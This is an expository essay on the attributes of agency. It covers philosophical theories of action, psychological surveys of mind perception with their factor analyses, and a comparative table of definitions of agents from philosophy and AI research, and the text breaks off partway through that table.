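# The attributes of agency: autonomy, responsibility, memory, emotion, recognition and communication

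## What agency means and which traditions list its attributes

Agency is the capacity to act, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* entry also uses the word for the exercise of it. An agent is a being with that capacity, unlike a thing that something else merely moves or uses, such as a hammer swung by a carpenter. Philosophers, psychologists, biologists, sociologists and computer scientists all use the term, and most of them need more than this definition, so they list attributes that an agent has. Many lists include intention, and some include autonomy, responsibility, memory, emotion, recognition or communication. The lists disagree partly because the people who wrote them hold different views and partly because they use "agency" in answering different questions.

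The verb "act" is loose. Acid acts on metal, and in that sense there is agency wherever one thing brings about a change in another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* entry distinguishes grades of activity. A fire acts on the log it burns. Ants building a nest, or a cat stalking a bird, act in a way that the fire does not. People also do things intentionally, such as knitting a sweater or protesting an injustice, and a tradition going back to Plato and Aristotle treats such actions as a display of reason. Other traditions disagree. Buddhist philosophers have discussed action without a self, and on some readings of the Daoist *Zhuangzi* the best action goes beyond thought. Hardly anyone who lists the attributes of agency wants to treat the fire and the knitter alike. The disagreement is over the cases between them, which now include software.

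### The standard account of action

When I raise my arm, my arm goes up, and Ludwig Wittgenstein asked what more there is to raising it than that. My arm may also go up if someone tickles me in my sleep, but then I haven't done anything. Early modern philosophers such as Descartes and Hobbes had explained the difference by a desire or an act of will. The answers that now dominate come from two twentieth-century philosophers.

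Elizabeth Anscombe (1957), in *Intention*, defined intentional actions as those to which the question "Why?" applies, in the sense that asks for a reason for acting. In her example, a man moves his arm up and down to work a pump, which he does to fill a house's water supply with poisoned water, because he wants the people inside dead. Each of these answers to "Why?" redescribes what he is doing, and his action is intentional under each description. If he replies that he did not know he was pumping water, the question does not apply, and his action is not intentional under that description. The question still applies if he answers "For no particular reason". O'Brien, in *Actions and questions*, calls this approach strikingly social. The label fits, because the test is a question that one person asks another.

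Donald Davidson (2001), in *Essays on Actions and Events*, whose first paper dates from 1963, explained action by the agent's mental states. Davidson held that someone who acts for a reason has a favourable attitude towards actions of some kind (a desire, a sense of duty, a passing whim) and believes that this action is of that kind. He called this pair of attitudes the primary reason. For example, Larry goes to the barber because he wants a haircut and believes that he can get one there.

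Davidson also claimed that the primary reason causes the action. He argued that a person can have a reason to do something, and do it, but not for that reason. Suppose Larry also wants a bottle of cream soda and believes that Gus sells it, but goes only for the haircut. Both pairs of desire and belief would justify the trip, but only the pair about the haircut explains it, because, according to Davidson, only that pair caused him to go.

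By this test, a person is the agent of an action if it is intentional under at least one description, so someone can be the agent of an accident. If I flip a switch, turn on the light, illuminate the room and unknowingly alert a prowler, Davidson counted this as one action with four descriptions. Because it is intentional under some of them, I am its agent under all of them, including alerting the prowler. Similarly, I am the agent of spilling my coffee if I mean to spill it, or if I tip out the cup on purpose believing it holds tea, because tipping out the cup and spilling the coffee are the same action. I am not the agent if the coffee spills because you jog my hand.

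Anscombe and Davidson share the standard conception of action, on which intentional action is the basic notion and acting intentionally is closely tied to acting for a reason. The standard theory adds Davidson's claim that the agent's mental states cause the behaviour. Anscombe gave the central place to people's ability to know what they are doing without observing themselves. Later versions of the theory also give intentions a role separate from beliefs and desires. I may want clean teeth and believe that a dentist would clean them, but still not go until I form the intention to go.

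The causal part has a well-known problem, which Davidson helped to identify. A climber wants to be rid of the weight of a man on the rope below, and knows that loosening his grip would do it. The thought so unnerves him that his hands slip. His desire and belief have caused the movement that would get him what he wants, but he has not acted. The theory therefore has to require that the desire and belief cause the movement in the right way. One proposal is that the movement must remain sensitive to circumstances. A climber who let go deliberately would have moved his hands differently if the rope had been stickier, but this climber would not have. There is no agreed solution, and Davidson doubted that anyone would find one.

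Critics have also argued that the standard theory's requirements for agency are too weak or too strong. Harry Frankfurt pointed out that persons, unlike other agents, care about which of their desires move them, and David Velleman concluded that a theory built from desires, beliefs and intentions leaves out the agent's own participation. By contrast, Barandiaran and colleagues (2009) described a "minimal agency" that doesn't require beliefs. Their minimal agent is a unified entity, distinct from its surroundings, that does something by itself according to a goal or norm. They think bacteria qualify.

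Alfred Mele replied to Velleman that the theory is meant to explain what it is to act intentionally, not to describe human action at its finest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly answers the objection about bacteria by saying that the theory is too demanding only if it is read as an account of all agency, when it may describe one central kind. This seems right, but a theory that covers only intentional agency can't show that something is not an agent at all. A bacterium or a computer program without beliefs is not an intentional agent, but it could still be an agent of some other kind.

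### Four things that share the word

A woman who puts the kettle on because she wants tea exercises agency in the sense just described, whether or not anyone sees her and whatever it feels like.

Perceived agency is the agency that observers attribute to something, rightly or wrongly. A man who swears at a printer for refusing to print is attributing agency to it. Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel reported in 1944 that people interpret the movements of animated objects on a screen by attributing desires and beliefs to the objects. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) warns that behaviour can be a poor guide to what goes on inside a system, and that an observer who mistakes mimicry for agency may also attribute responsibility to the system.

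The sense of agency is the acting person's "feeling of control over actions and their consequences" (Moore, 2016, *What Is the Sense of Agency and Why Does it Matter?*). *Reconceptualizing the sense of agency* gives the example of pressing a light switch, seeing the room brighten, and feeling that you did it. On one account, the feeling arises when the brain's prediction of a movement's effects matches the sensory feedback. The psychologist Daniel Wegner collected cases in which people felt that they had caused something they had not, or did not feel responsible for their own movements. He also argued that conscious intentions precede our actions without causing them, which most philosophers reject. The feeling of agency can sometimes be mistaken and still be connected to actual agency.

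Moral agency is the capacity to act rightly or wrongly and, on most accounts, to answer for it. A motorist who drives through a red light is open to blame, but a dog that runs into the road is not, even though the dog also did something. *Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence* (2024) makes the same distinction for machines, since one can treat an artificial system as an intentional agent without holding it morally responsible. Intentional and moral agency are easy to confuse because, as Davidson observed, attributions of agency are typically accusations or assignments of responsibility.

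These distinctions determine what a finding is evidence for. A survey in which people rate a chatbot as good at planning measures perceived agency. An experiment in which people feel less in control when software completes their sentences measures their sense of agency. Neither result establishes whether the chatbot or the software has agency.

### Who draws up the lists

Philosophers of action ask what an action is, so their lists focus on intentions, reasons and plans. Their field also covers topics beyond their definitions of agency. *The Routledge Handbook of Philosophy of Agency* includes responsibility, autonomy, emotions, personal identity and animal agency, though including a topic does not make it a condition for being an agent.

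Psychologists study which capacities people attribute to agents and which cues they rely on. Infants respond to objects that start moving by themselves or react to them, but no single cue of this kind is necessary or sufficient for people to see an agent. In a 2007 survey, adults compared the mental capacities of a range of characters, and their answers produced a list that includes memory, emotion recognition and communication. Such a list describes patterns in people's judgements rather than the capacities the characters actually have.

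In computing, agency raises the practical question of what to build and which of the resulting systems to call agents. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook defines an agent as something that perceives its environment and acts on it. The book had the phrase "intelligent agent" on its cover in 1995, according to *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025). The definition is deliberately broad. According to *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025), AI researchers set much looser conditions for agency than those that apply to humans. An engineer who calls a program an agent usually takes no position on whether it has intentions.

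Biologists, and the philosophers who work with them, ask what organisms do that stones do not. Their answers centre on self-maintenance, as when a bacterium regulates its exchanges with its surroundings to keep itself in existence. Barandiaran and colleagues also require a metabolism, so on their account artificial systems lack even the minimal agency of a bacterium. If self-maintenance of any kind were enough, however, a traumatic memory might be an agent, since it persists in the brain despite a person's efforts to suppress it. *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* (2025) gives this example, but is itself about the agency of everyday deliberation, which involves modelling the world, comparing the consequences of different actions and picking the one that best serves one's goals. Such a definition excludes both the memory and the bacterium, but it does not refute the biologists'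 accounts, because they are not about deliberation.

Sociologists ask who or what makes a difference. For Bruno Latour, anything that alters a state of affairs can have agency, including a speed bump. Werner Rammert and Ingo Schulz-Schaeffer distinguished levels of agency to avoid either reserving it for humans or erasing the differences between people and things. *Extended Creativity* (2025) describes these levels as follows: causal agency is the basic capacity to produce effects; contingent agency is the ability to respond to context and choose among alternatives; and intentional agency is acting with purpose or reflection. Observers often attribute intentional agency to a thing, and it need not be intrinsic to that thing. A speed bump has causal agency, while a navigation program that picks a new route when a road closes seems to have contingent agency as well.

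Lawyers and economists also use "agent" to mean someone who acts on behalf of another person, the principal, as an attorney does for a client. This kind of agency depends on an arrangement between two parties, so a list of someone's inner capacities would not reveal it. The AI agents now on sale are supposed to be agents in this sense too.

### Three claims that a listed attribute can make

Authors who list an attribute of agency can be making different claims about it. The strongest is that nothing without the attribute is an agent. The standard conception makes this claim about the capacity to act intentionally, if it is read as an account of all agency. One clear case of an agent that lacks the attribute is enough to refute such a claim, which is why bacteria matter so much to the argument.

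A claim of degree is that the more of the attribute a thing has, the more of an agent it is. The philosopher Leonard Dung's agency profile is built for claims like this. *Agentic AI, Medical Morality, and the Transformation of the Patient-Physician Relationship* (2026) describes the profile as having several dimensions, including goal-directedness, autonomy, efficacy, planning and intentionality, and a system can be high on one and low on another. Testing a claim of degree requires comparing cases that differ only in the attribute. An author can combine a claim of degree with a requirement by setting a minimum for the attribute and counting degrees above it.

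The weakest claim is that an attribute tends to accompany agency. For example, most agents we know have memories and express emotions, which would be worth knowing even if some agents did neither. Supporting such a claim requires samples and correlations, and a single exception does not refute it.

Confusing one of these claims with another can create a dispute, as happens with autonomy. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), which reports experiments on how people assign causes when AI is involved, uses "agent" and "autonomy" almost interchangeably and pairs greater agency with greater autonomy throughout. It explains that the experiments varied the system's autonomy and held fixed the other components of agency, such as efficacy and the complexity of its goals. *Extended Creativity* distinguishes autonomy from agency, and holds that a highly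 autonomous system still lacks agency if it has no meaningful impact on its creative surroundings. Both claims can be true, because more autonomy can mean more agency when the other components are held constant, even if autonomy alone is not enough.

A real disagreement remains over whether agency requires impact. A poet who writes all night and burns the pages at dawn changes nothing in literature, but by Davidson's test she has clearly acted. *Extended Creativity* requires impact because it defines agency as the capacity to produce effects within a given system. That definition addresses a sociologist's question, so a philosopher of action has little reason to accept the requirement.

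None of this shows that agency requires autonomy. A call-centre clerk might have to read a script word for word while a supervisor listens. She has very little autonomy in the experimenters' sense, which is freedom from outside control together with setting one's own goals and means. But she still reads the script on purpose, and she does it for a reason, which is to keep her job. If that makes her an agent, then agency does not require much autonomy in this sense. The example is consistent with the view that autonomy comes with more agency, since she could have less agency than a colleague who may depart from the script. It is also consistent with the claim that agents are mostly autonomous, because a single exception does not refute a claim about most agents.

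## How surveys put memory, emotion recognition and communication on the list

Neither Anscombe nor Davidson made memory, emotion recognition or communication a condition of agency. These capacities joined the list largely because of an online survey by three Harvard psychologists, reported in *Dimensions of Mind Perception* (Gray, Gray and Wegner, 2007). The psychologists wanted to know how people compare minds, not to define agency. Their analysis of the answers produced two groups of capacities, which they named Experience and Agency. Memory, emotion recognition and communication were all in the Agency group.

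### Thirteen characters, compared in pairs

Visitors to the website chose one survey from a set of 24. Eighteen surveys each covered one mental capacity, and the other six covered personal judgements, such as which character the respondent would save from destruction. In the memory survey, respondents saw two characters side by side and judged which was "more capable of remembering things" on a five-point scale, with "both equally" in the middle. They did this for all 78 possible pairs of the 13 characters.

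The characters were a frog, a pet spaniel, a wild chimpanzee, a seven-week-old fetus, a baby, a five-year-old girl, a woman, a man, the respondent, a man in a persistent vegetative state, a dead woman, God and the robot Kismet. Each came with a few lines of description. Respondents read that Kismet perceives social signals and responds with its gaze, facial expression, posture and babbling, so they knew it could communicate in a limited way. Its description included nothing about whether it could remember or plan.

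Gray and colleagues analysed 2,399 completed surveys, or about 100 for each of the 24 topics. There may have been fewer respondents than surveys, since anyone could take more than one. The respondents were volunteers who had followed links from psychology websites. Their average age was 30, and 64% were female, 78% white and 70% Christian.

For each capacity, the researchers averaged the answers to give every character a single score. The two factors come entirely from the resulting table of 13 rows and 18 columns.

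### From 18 capacities to two factors

Factor analysis looks for columns in such a table that rise and fall together. If the characters with high scores for fear also have high scores for hunger and pain, one underlying scale can replace all three columns. Gray and colleagues used a closely related method, principal component analysis. It finds the weighted mixture of the 18 capacities that captures the most variation between characters, then the mixture that captures the most of what is left, and so on. Each capacity contributes one unit of variance (a measure of how widely scores spread), so there are 18 units in total. A mixture's eigenvalue is the number of units it captures. The first mixture had an eigenvalue of 15.85, which is 88% of the total. The second had an eigenvalue of 1.46, or 8%, and the remaining mixtures captured the other 4%.

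A mixture that captures 88% of the variation contains some of nearly every capacity, which makes it hard to interpret. The researchers therefore rotated the solution. If the capacities are points on a map and the two mixtures are its axes, rotation turns the axes until as many points as possible lie close to one axis or the other, while the points stay where they are. The turned axes are the Experience and Agency factors, which are almost the same size. Squaring and summing the published loadings gives 48.5% of the variance for Experience and 47.6% for Agency, again 96% in total. The figures of 88% and 8% describe the mixtures before rotation, not the Experience and Agency factors.

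A loading is the correlation between a capacity and a factor, and its square is the share of the capacity's variance that goes with the factor. Seven capacities loaded more heavily on Agency than on Experience:

| Capacity | Loading on Agency | Loading on Experience | Variance explained by Agency | Variance explained by Experience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-control | .97 | .18 | 94% | 3% |
| Morality | .93 | .35 | 86% | 12% |
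| Memory | .91 | .33 | 83% | 11% |
| Emotion recognition | .83 | .54 | 69% | 29% |
| Planning | .82 | .55 | 67% | 30% |
| Communication | .74 | .66 | 55% | 44% |
| Thought | .73 | .68 | 53% | 46% |

Memory is tied more closely to Agency than planning is, although planning sounds more like something an agent needs. Emotion recognition is tied to Agency about as closely as planning is. Communication splits almost evenly between the two factors, leaning slightly towards Agency. Even desire, an Experience capacity that splits 58% Experience to 41% Agency, is tied more closely to its factor than communication is. The wording may partly explain this. Respondents judged which character was more capable of "conveying thoughts or feelings to others", so they may have rated a character lower on communication if they thought it had no feelings to convey.

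The researchers chose the name "agency" after seeing which capacities went together. They didn't ask respondents about agency itself. Memory is on the list because the characters that people thought were good at remembering were mostly the ones they thought were good at self-control and telling right from wrong. This shows only that memory tends to accompany perceived agency.

The result also depends on which 13 characters the researchers picked. Harvard Gazette's *What does it mean to have a mind?*, the university's own account of the study, reports that ordinary adults scored highest on both factors and the dead woman lowest. The baby was high on Experience and low on Agency. Respondents gave God a great deal of Agency but little Experience, since, as Kurt Gray put it, people find it hard to imagine God sharing their feelings or desires. The robot had very little Experience and a moderate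 amount of Agency. *Perceived Agency Changes Performance and Moral Trust in Robots* (Frazier, McCurry and colleagues, 2022) puts its Agency at about the same level as the five-year-old girl's. The analysis can tell the factors apart because characters like God, the robot and the baby score much higher on one than the other. There are so few of these characters that replacing God with one more animal could have changed the loadings noticeably.

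The two factors predicted different moral judgements. In one survey, respondents imagined that both characters had caused a person's death and decided which deserved punishment more. Their answers followed Agency more closely than Experience. In another, they decided which character it would be more painful to harm, and their answers followed Experience. Telling right from wrong is one of the capacities that make up Agency, which helps explain its link to punishment. People who think that a dog can't tell right from wrong are unlikely to want it punished.

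Ratings also varied with respondents' religious beliefs and politics. Those with stronger religious beliefs saw more Agency in God and less in the chimpanzee, the dog, the girl and the woman. Republicans saw less Agency in the robot than Democrats did. Gray and colleagues ran 234 comparisons of this kind and found 23 statistically significant differences. Chance alone would produce about half that many at the usual 5% threshold, so some of these differences are probably due to chance.

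### Sorting beings or sorting capacities

Weisman, Dweck and Markman (2017), in *Rethinking people’s conceptions of mental life*, argued that people had misunderstood what the survey measured. Each respondent had judged many characters on one capacity, which is a good way to find out how people rank characters, but not which capacities they think belong together. Suppose one group of people ranks a bicycle, a car and a lorry by weight, and another group ranks them by noise. The rankings will match, even if nobody in either group sees any connection between weight and noise. Similarly, characters may come out in the same order for joy and for pain without anyone thinking that the two are closely related.

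Weisman and colleagues therefore reversed the task. Participants rated beings on 40 capacities, from 0 ("not at all capable") to 6 ("highly capable"). The researchers began with a beetle and a robot because people disagree about what these can do. If some participants grant a robot pride and others don't, researchers can see what else the first group grants it. In the first study, 405 participants each rated either the beetle or the robot, and the second study repeated this with 406. In the third, participants rated both side by side. In the fourth, 431 people each rated one of 21 things, from a stapler to an adult human. The four studies included more than 1,400 US adults.

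All four studies produced the same three factors. "Body" covered sensations such as hunger, pain and tiredness, and accounted for 35% to 40% of the variance. "Heart" covered moral capacities and emotions such as pride and guilt, and accounted for 26% to 31%. "Mind" covered perception, memory and the pursuit of goals, and accounted for 16% to 20%.

Neither Experience nor Agency appeared as a single factor. Of the seven capacities in the old Agency group, remembering things, communicating with others and working toward a goal fell under the mind factor. Understanding how others are feeling, telling right from wrong and self-restraint fell under heart, as did having thoughts in two of the four studies. The capacities also divided more clearly between factors. In the first study, memory loaded .71 on mind and communication .64, and neither loaded above .21 in absolute value on the other two factors.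 Emotion recognition loaded .72 on heart.

The standard conception of action suggests that having intentions should be central to any agency factor, but it loaded about equally on body, heart and mind. Having free will loaded on the same factor as hunger and pain. Weisman and colleagues suggest that participants understood free will as the ability to start moving without an outside cause, which animals have, rather than as rational self-determination. If so, researchers can't find out whether people see a machine as an agent in the philosophers' sense simply by asking them whether it has free will.

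Two further experiments tested whether the change of method or the longer list of capacities explained the new result. In one, 248 people took the 2007 survey with its original 18 capacities, and their answers produced two factors much like the original ones. In the other, 549 people compared the 13 characters in pairs on the new list of 40 capacities, which also produced two factors. The longer list alone did not produce three factors, so the change of method must explain most of the difference. This strongly supports the criticism, even though only 7 to 22 people rated each capacity.

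The repeat of the 2007 survey also shows how misleading the 88% and 8% can be. Weisman and colleagues found that their two factors explained 42% and 39% of the variance, and contrasted these roughly equal shares with the lopsided original ones. But they were comparing their figures after rotation with the original figures before rotation, and the original shares were also roughly equal after rotation.

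With the original wording, which mentions conveying feelings, communication again loaded almost equally on the two factors, at .72 on Agency and .68 on Experience. In the experiment with 40 capacities, which used the shorter wording "communicating with others", the loadings were .62 and .38. This difference is what one would expect if the mention of feelings had raised communication's loading on Experience, though the longer list may also have shifted the factors themselves.

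The new method only partly solves the old problem. In the first three studies, doing computations had a loading of between −.73 and −.79 on the body factor, so participants who said a being couldn't feel hunger or pain tended to say it could compute. Most of that pattern presumably comes from robots, which compute and don't get hungry, and beetles, which do the reverse. The largest factor therefore partly reflects the difference between beetles and robots. Weisman and colleagues originally planned to analyse the two characters separately, but dropped the plan because it would have hidden important differences between them. They report that the separate analyses still distinguished emotions from perceptions. The fourth study is better evidence, since the three factors reappeared across 21 very different things.

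### Agency in two parts

Malle (2019), in *How Many Dimensions of Mind Perception Really Are There?*, also questioned the Agency factor. Planning and self-control are plausible marks of an agent, but memory, emotion recognition and morality are "less obviously agentic". The 2007 list also had no items on perception, so no perception factor could emerge, and it represented some kinds of capacity by a single item.

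In Malle's first study, 148 students each rated one of 16 agents, including a city council and a large company, on 28 capacities. The ratings yielded three components. Moral and Mental Regulation (25.1% of the variance) included values, obligations, deliberating and choosing. Affect (22.7%) resembled the old Experience factor. Reality Interaction (15.6%) included perceiving, knowing and remembering. The old Agency factor was split, with planning, morality and empathy (Malle's replacement for emotion recognition) under Moral and Mental Regulation, and memory and communication under Reality Interaction.

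The split appeared again in a second study of 415 people, who rated an adult, a two-year-old, a cat or a home care robot on up to 54 capacities. Three components explained 65.2% of the variance. In the last study, 304 people judged what an adult, a toddler or a robot could do, and the same three components explained 71.1%. Another 159 people in that study said which capacities they would want a robot to have. Their answers fitted five components better, with moral capacities separate from social ones and positive emotions separate from negative ones. People choosing a robot's capacities may well make distinctions that they don't make when judging what it can do, such as between cheerfulness and anger.

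Malle and Weisman's team both grouped memory and communication with perception, and emotion recognition with morality. They differed on planning, which Malle placed with morality, while Weisman and colleagues found "working toward a goal" alongside memory. The wording could explain this difference too. The 2007 item had combined planning and pursuing a goal, as "making plans and working toward" a goal. A beetle crossing a path towards food is working toward a goal, but few people would say that it had made a plan.

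Malle treats the two halves of Agency as more specific meanings of the word. In the first, Moral and Mental Regulation, an agent governs its own conduct and takes account of other minds. In the second, Reality Interaction, it perceives its surroundings, learns, communicates and acts. A chess program that remembers every game could have a good deal of agency in the second sense and almost none in the first. However, when Malle used a rotation that lets components correlate, the two halves correlated at roughly .3 to .5 in the various samples, so they still share some of the original Agency factor.

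### Why the two factors remain in use

Other researchers think one factor is enough. Tzelios, Williams and colleagues (2022), in *Evidence of the unidimensional structure of mind perception*, had students rate 40 or more entities each, from a chair and a virus to Google and an adult human. A single dimension, running from no mind to a highly developed one, explained between 80% and 85% of the variance in all four studies. That is close to the 88% that the first factor explained in 2007, before rotation divided it between Experience and Agency. But each study included only a few capacities, 11 across all four, and Tzelios and colleagues acknowledge that a longer list might have changed the result.

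By one strict standard, the 2007 data would not have supported a second dimension either. Parallel analysis, the test Malle prefers, keeps a component only if its eigenvalue is at least as large as the one random data would produce in the same position. With 13 characters there can be at most 12 components, and they share 18 units of variance, so their average eigenvalue in random data would be 1.5. The second-largest would be higher than that, and the actual second eigenvalue was 1.46. However, a small component has difficulty passing this test when it comes after a very large one. The first component left only 2.15 units, and the second accounted for about two-thirds of them. Random variation is also unlikely to have produced nearly the same second dimension when Weisman and colleagues repeated the survey ten years later.

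The best argument for two factors is that they work well for comparing beings, as when asking whether people see a chatbot as more of an agent than a dog. Weisman and colleagues themselves think that people may use Experience and Agency to compare different beings, and body, heart and mind to divide up mental life. The broad division also keeps reappearing. *Beliefs About the Development of Mental Life*, which reports how US adults think children's minds develop, found a sharp distinction between bodily sensation and "cognition and control", and relates it to similar divisions in all three of the earlier models. None of this supports the particular list of seven capacities, because a division between feeling and thinking could survive even if communication moved from one side to the other.

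Researchers studying AI still use the two-factor model. *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (2025) acknowledges that studies typically find people perceive one, two or three dimensions of mind. Banks and Li (2026), in *Mind Perception Influences Perceived AI Companionability*, considered both three-factor models but chose the two-factor model from 2007 for their experiment with an AI companion. On a seven-point scale, their participants gave AI in general an average of 4.24 for agentic capacities and 2.31 for experiential ones, a pattern much like the robot's in 2007. By contrast, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute to Them*, had people rate language models on 40 separate capacities, much as Weisman and colleagues had done for beetles and robots.

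Some studies keep the two factors but drop most of the capacities on the list. *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (2025), which compares perceptions of different AI systems, measured Agency with two items, one on making plans and working towards goals and one on self-control. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, an experiment with 199 mock jurors, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) also measured it with one item on each. Neither study measured perceptions of memory, emotion recognition or communication. Their findings about "agency" are therefore about perceived planning and self-control, and may not hold for the other five capacities.

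The shorter measure has other drawbacks. Nguyen and colleagues found almost no correlation between how much agency people saw in AI and how much fault they assigned to an AI system that had contributed to harm (r = .12, 95% confidence interval −.02 to .25). But answers to the two agency items were only moderately consistent, with a reliability of .60 compared with .92 for the two experience items, and an unreliable measure makes correlations look weaker. The jurors had also rated the AI systems they used every day, rather than the one in the case before them. The result rules out a strong link between blame and this general measure of perceived agency, but people may still blame a particular system more when they see it as an agent.

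### The Perceived Agency scale

In 2024, J. Gregory Trafton and three other robotics researchers published the Perceived Agency scale, a questionnaire that measures only perceived agency. Its definition and items are on the *Perceived Agency (PA) Scale* page of the HRI Scale Database, a catalogue of questionnaires about human–robot interaction. By this definition, people perceive agency in something when they can see its actions as driven mainly by its "internal thoughts and feelings" and less by its surroundings. A robot that crosses an empty room to straighten a picture therefore gives a much stronger impression of agency than one that stops because it has hit a wall.

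The scale has 13 items. Four concern purpose: the entity acts with purpose, has goals, can create new goals and wanted to perform its actions. Another four are social: the entity can communicate with people, can show emotions to them, treats others as if they had a mind, and changes its behaviour according to how people treat it. The remaining five concern versatility, including whether the entity can adapt to different situations, how well it would act in a local theatre production, and how well it would plan, cook and host a dinner party. A fourteenth statement, that the entity has a face, is used only to check whether respondents are paying attention.

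Trafton and colleagues started with a definition and looked for items that fitted it, whereas the 2007 researchers started with a list of capacities and named the groups afterwards. Trafton and colleagues' scale has full marks on the HRI Scale Database's 13-point checklist. Its developers recruited at least ten people for every initial item, tested how the items related to one another, explained which ones they removed, and reported tests of reliability and validity. The checklist mostly records whether researchers took and reported these steps, so full marks do not show how well the scale performed in each test. *The Perception of Agency* (Trafton, Frazier and colleagues, 2023) also describes work on a shorter form.

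The definition explains why communicating and showing emotion are on the scale. Observers can't see a robot's thoughts or feelings, so they infer them from what it does, and speech and facial expressions are the most obvious evidence. Frazier and colleagues, from the same research group, had already adapted a definition from the philosopher Daniel Dennett that mentions "internal cognitive and/or emotional states", but they didn't ask participants about communication or emotion. Participants watched a video of a robot joining a queue or entering a lift, where it either behaved politely, or pushed in or stood too close to someone. They then rated whether the robot had acted intentionally, been aware of what it was doing, chosen to do it and wanted to do it. They rated the polite robot higher for intention and awareness.

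The Perceived Agency scale counts displays of emotion as evidence of agency, without requiring that the robot feel any. The 2007 model would place emotion largely under Experience, since joy, rage and fear all loaded more heavily there than on Agency. The scale also omits memory and self-control, although self-control loaded most heavily on Agency in 2007. Suppose a museum robot jokes with visitors and looks sad when they leave, but forgets each of them at once. On the Perceived Agency scale, the jokes and sad looks would raise its score, and the forgetting would not directly lower it. On the 2007 list, the forgetting would count against its Agency, and the sad looks would probably add more to its Experience. On the two-item measure, none of this behavior would count unless it changed people's opinion of how well the robot plans or controls itself.

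## A count of the attributes across thirteen published accounts

The 2007 survey and the Perceived Agency scale both concern how people see agents, but only the survey includes memory and morality under Agency. Accounts from philosophy and computing differ even more. Comparing thirteen accounts shows which attributes recur and which appear in only one or two.

The thirteen accounts come from psychology, philosophy, computing and robotics. They are an illustrative sample, not a systematic review, in which researchers would search databases with fixed terms and screen every result. The totals therefore can't show how common an attribute is in the literature as a whole.

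### What each account lists

Two of the accounts concern perceived agency: the group of seven capacities that Gray and colleagues found, and the Perceived Agency scale by Trafton and colleagues, which the HRI Scale Database reproduces. The psychologist Albert Bandura wrote about human agency itself, meaning acts that people do intentionally. *Machine Agency in Human-Machine Networks; Impacts and Trust Implications* (Engen, Pickering and Walland, 2016) lists Bandura's four attributes as intentionality, forethought, self-reactiveness and self-reflectiveness. For example, a woman shows intentionality when she decides to run a marathon, forethought when she works out how far she must be able to run by March, self-reactiveness when she goes out to train despite the rain, and self-reflectiveness when she asks whether she is training sensibly. Engen and colleagues hold that machines have no intentions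 of their own, and so no agency in this sense.

Philosophers supplied three of the lists. *Beyond Personhood* (Dai, 2024) quotes the definition by Christian List and Philip Pettit, who wrote about whether groups can be agents. They define an agent as something that has states representing how things are, has states specifying how it requires things to be, and can process the two and intervene when they don't match. A robot that stands fallen bottles upright would qualify, and List and Pettit use a simple robot as an example. They give separate conditions for holding an agent responsible, so responsibility is not part of their definition of agency.

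Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders proposed three criteria for artificial agents in 2004. *Exploring Agentic Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Wissuchek and Zschech, 2025) lists them as interactivity (affecting the environment and being affected by it), autonomy, and adaptability (learning from past interactions). Because these criteria leave out goals, Wissuchek and Zschech added a fourth condition, that goals or norms guide the behaviour, which they took from Barandiaran and colleagues' account of minimal agency. The third philosophical list is the set of dimensions in Leonard Dung's 2024 agency profile.

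The other seven accounts come from research on AI. The shortest, in Russell and Norvig's *Artificial Intelligence* (1995), required only perceiving and acting. They separately described a rational agent, which does whatever will make it most successful. The agent need not represent the standard of success, which they called a performance measure. An engineer could score a cleaning robot by the dirt it collects, even if the robot does not represent a clean floor as its goal.

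Michael Wooldridge and Nicholas Jennings described a "weak notion of agency", also published in 1995. *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (Bent, 2025) lists its four properties: autonomy, the social ability to interact with other agents, perception of the environment with timely responses to it, and initiative in pursuing goals. The count leaves out their stronger notion, which includes humanlike properties such as belief and obligation.

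In *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?* (1996), Franklin and Graesser wanted a definition that would exclude ordinary software. Their autonomous agent is part of an environment, senses it and acts on it over time. It pursues its own agenda, and its actions affect what it will sense later. They summed this up as four properties required of every agent, which must be reactive, autonomous, goal-oriented and temporally continuous. Five more properties are optional and distinguish kinds of agent, such as those that learn, communicate, move between machines or have a believable personality and emotional state. A spell checker that someone runs on a finished letter is typically not an agent, but one that monitors typing and corrects errors as they occur might be.

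The four recent AI accounts treat agency as a matter of degree. *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (Chan, Salganik and colleagues, 2023) lists four characteristics that tend to increase it: underspecification, which means that a system can reach a goal without being told how; directness of impact, which means that it affects the world without a human stepping in; goal-directedness; and long-term planning. For example, someone who uses a search engine to review the literature on a topic still has to find the papers, read them and write the review. A system that did all this from the name of the topic would be more agentic. Chan and colleagues knew that psychologists also describe agents as remembering, controlling themselves and communicating, but left these off their list.

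Yonadav Shavit and colleagues, also in 2023, described agentic AI systems as able to take actions that keep contributing to goals over an extended period, without anyone specifying the behaviour in advance. According to Bent, their four dimensions are goal complexity, environmental complexity, adaptability and independent execution. Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel, in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, chose autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality.

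For Bent, an agent must have a measurable effect on its environment, direct its behaviour towards goals and keep track of the state of its environment. Systems that meet all three requirements differ in their degree of environmental interaction, learning and adaptation, autonomy, goal complexity and temporal coherence. Bent calls this "agenticness" rather than "agency", because "agency" suggests intentional action within a social or moral framework. The account therefore covers what makes software an agent and does not address human agency.

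### Strict and loose totals

In the table, N means that an account names the attribute in its definition, or as a heading or questionnaire item on its list. Near synonyms count, such as "efficacy" for the capacity to act and "forethought" for planning. An i means that the attribute is only implied, because an explanation mentions or presupposes it. The strict total includes only N, and the loose total includes both. Neither includes the properties that Franklin and Graesser called optional.

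| Account | Capacity to act | Goals or intention | Autonomy | Planning | Learning | Memory or persistence | Communication | Emotion | Emotion recognition | Responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gray and colleagues, 2007 | i | i | – | N | – | N | N | i | N | i |
| Bandura | N | N | i | N | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| Russell and Norvig, 1995 | N | i | i | – | i | i | – | – | – | – |
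| Wooldridge and Jennings, 1995 | N | N | N | – | – | – | N | – | – | – |
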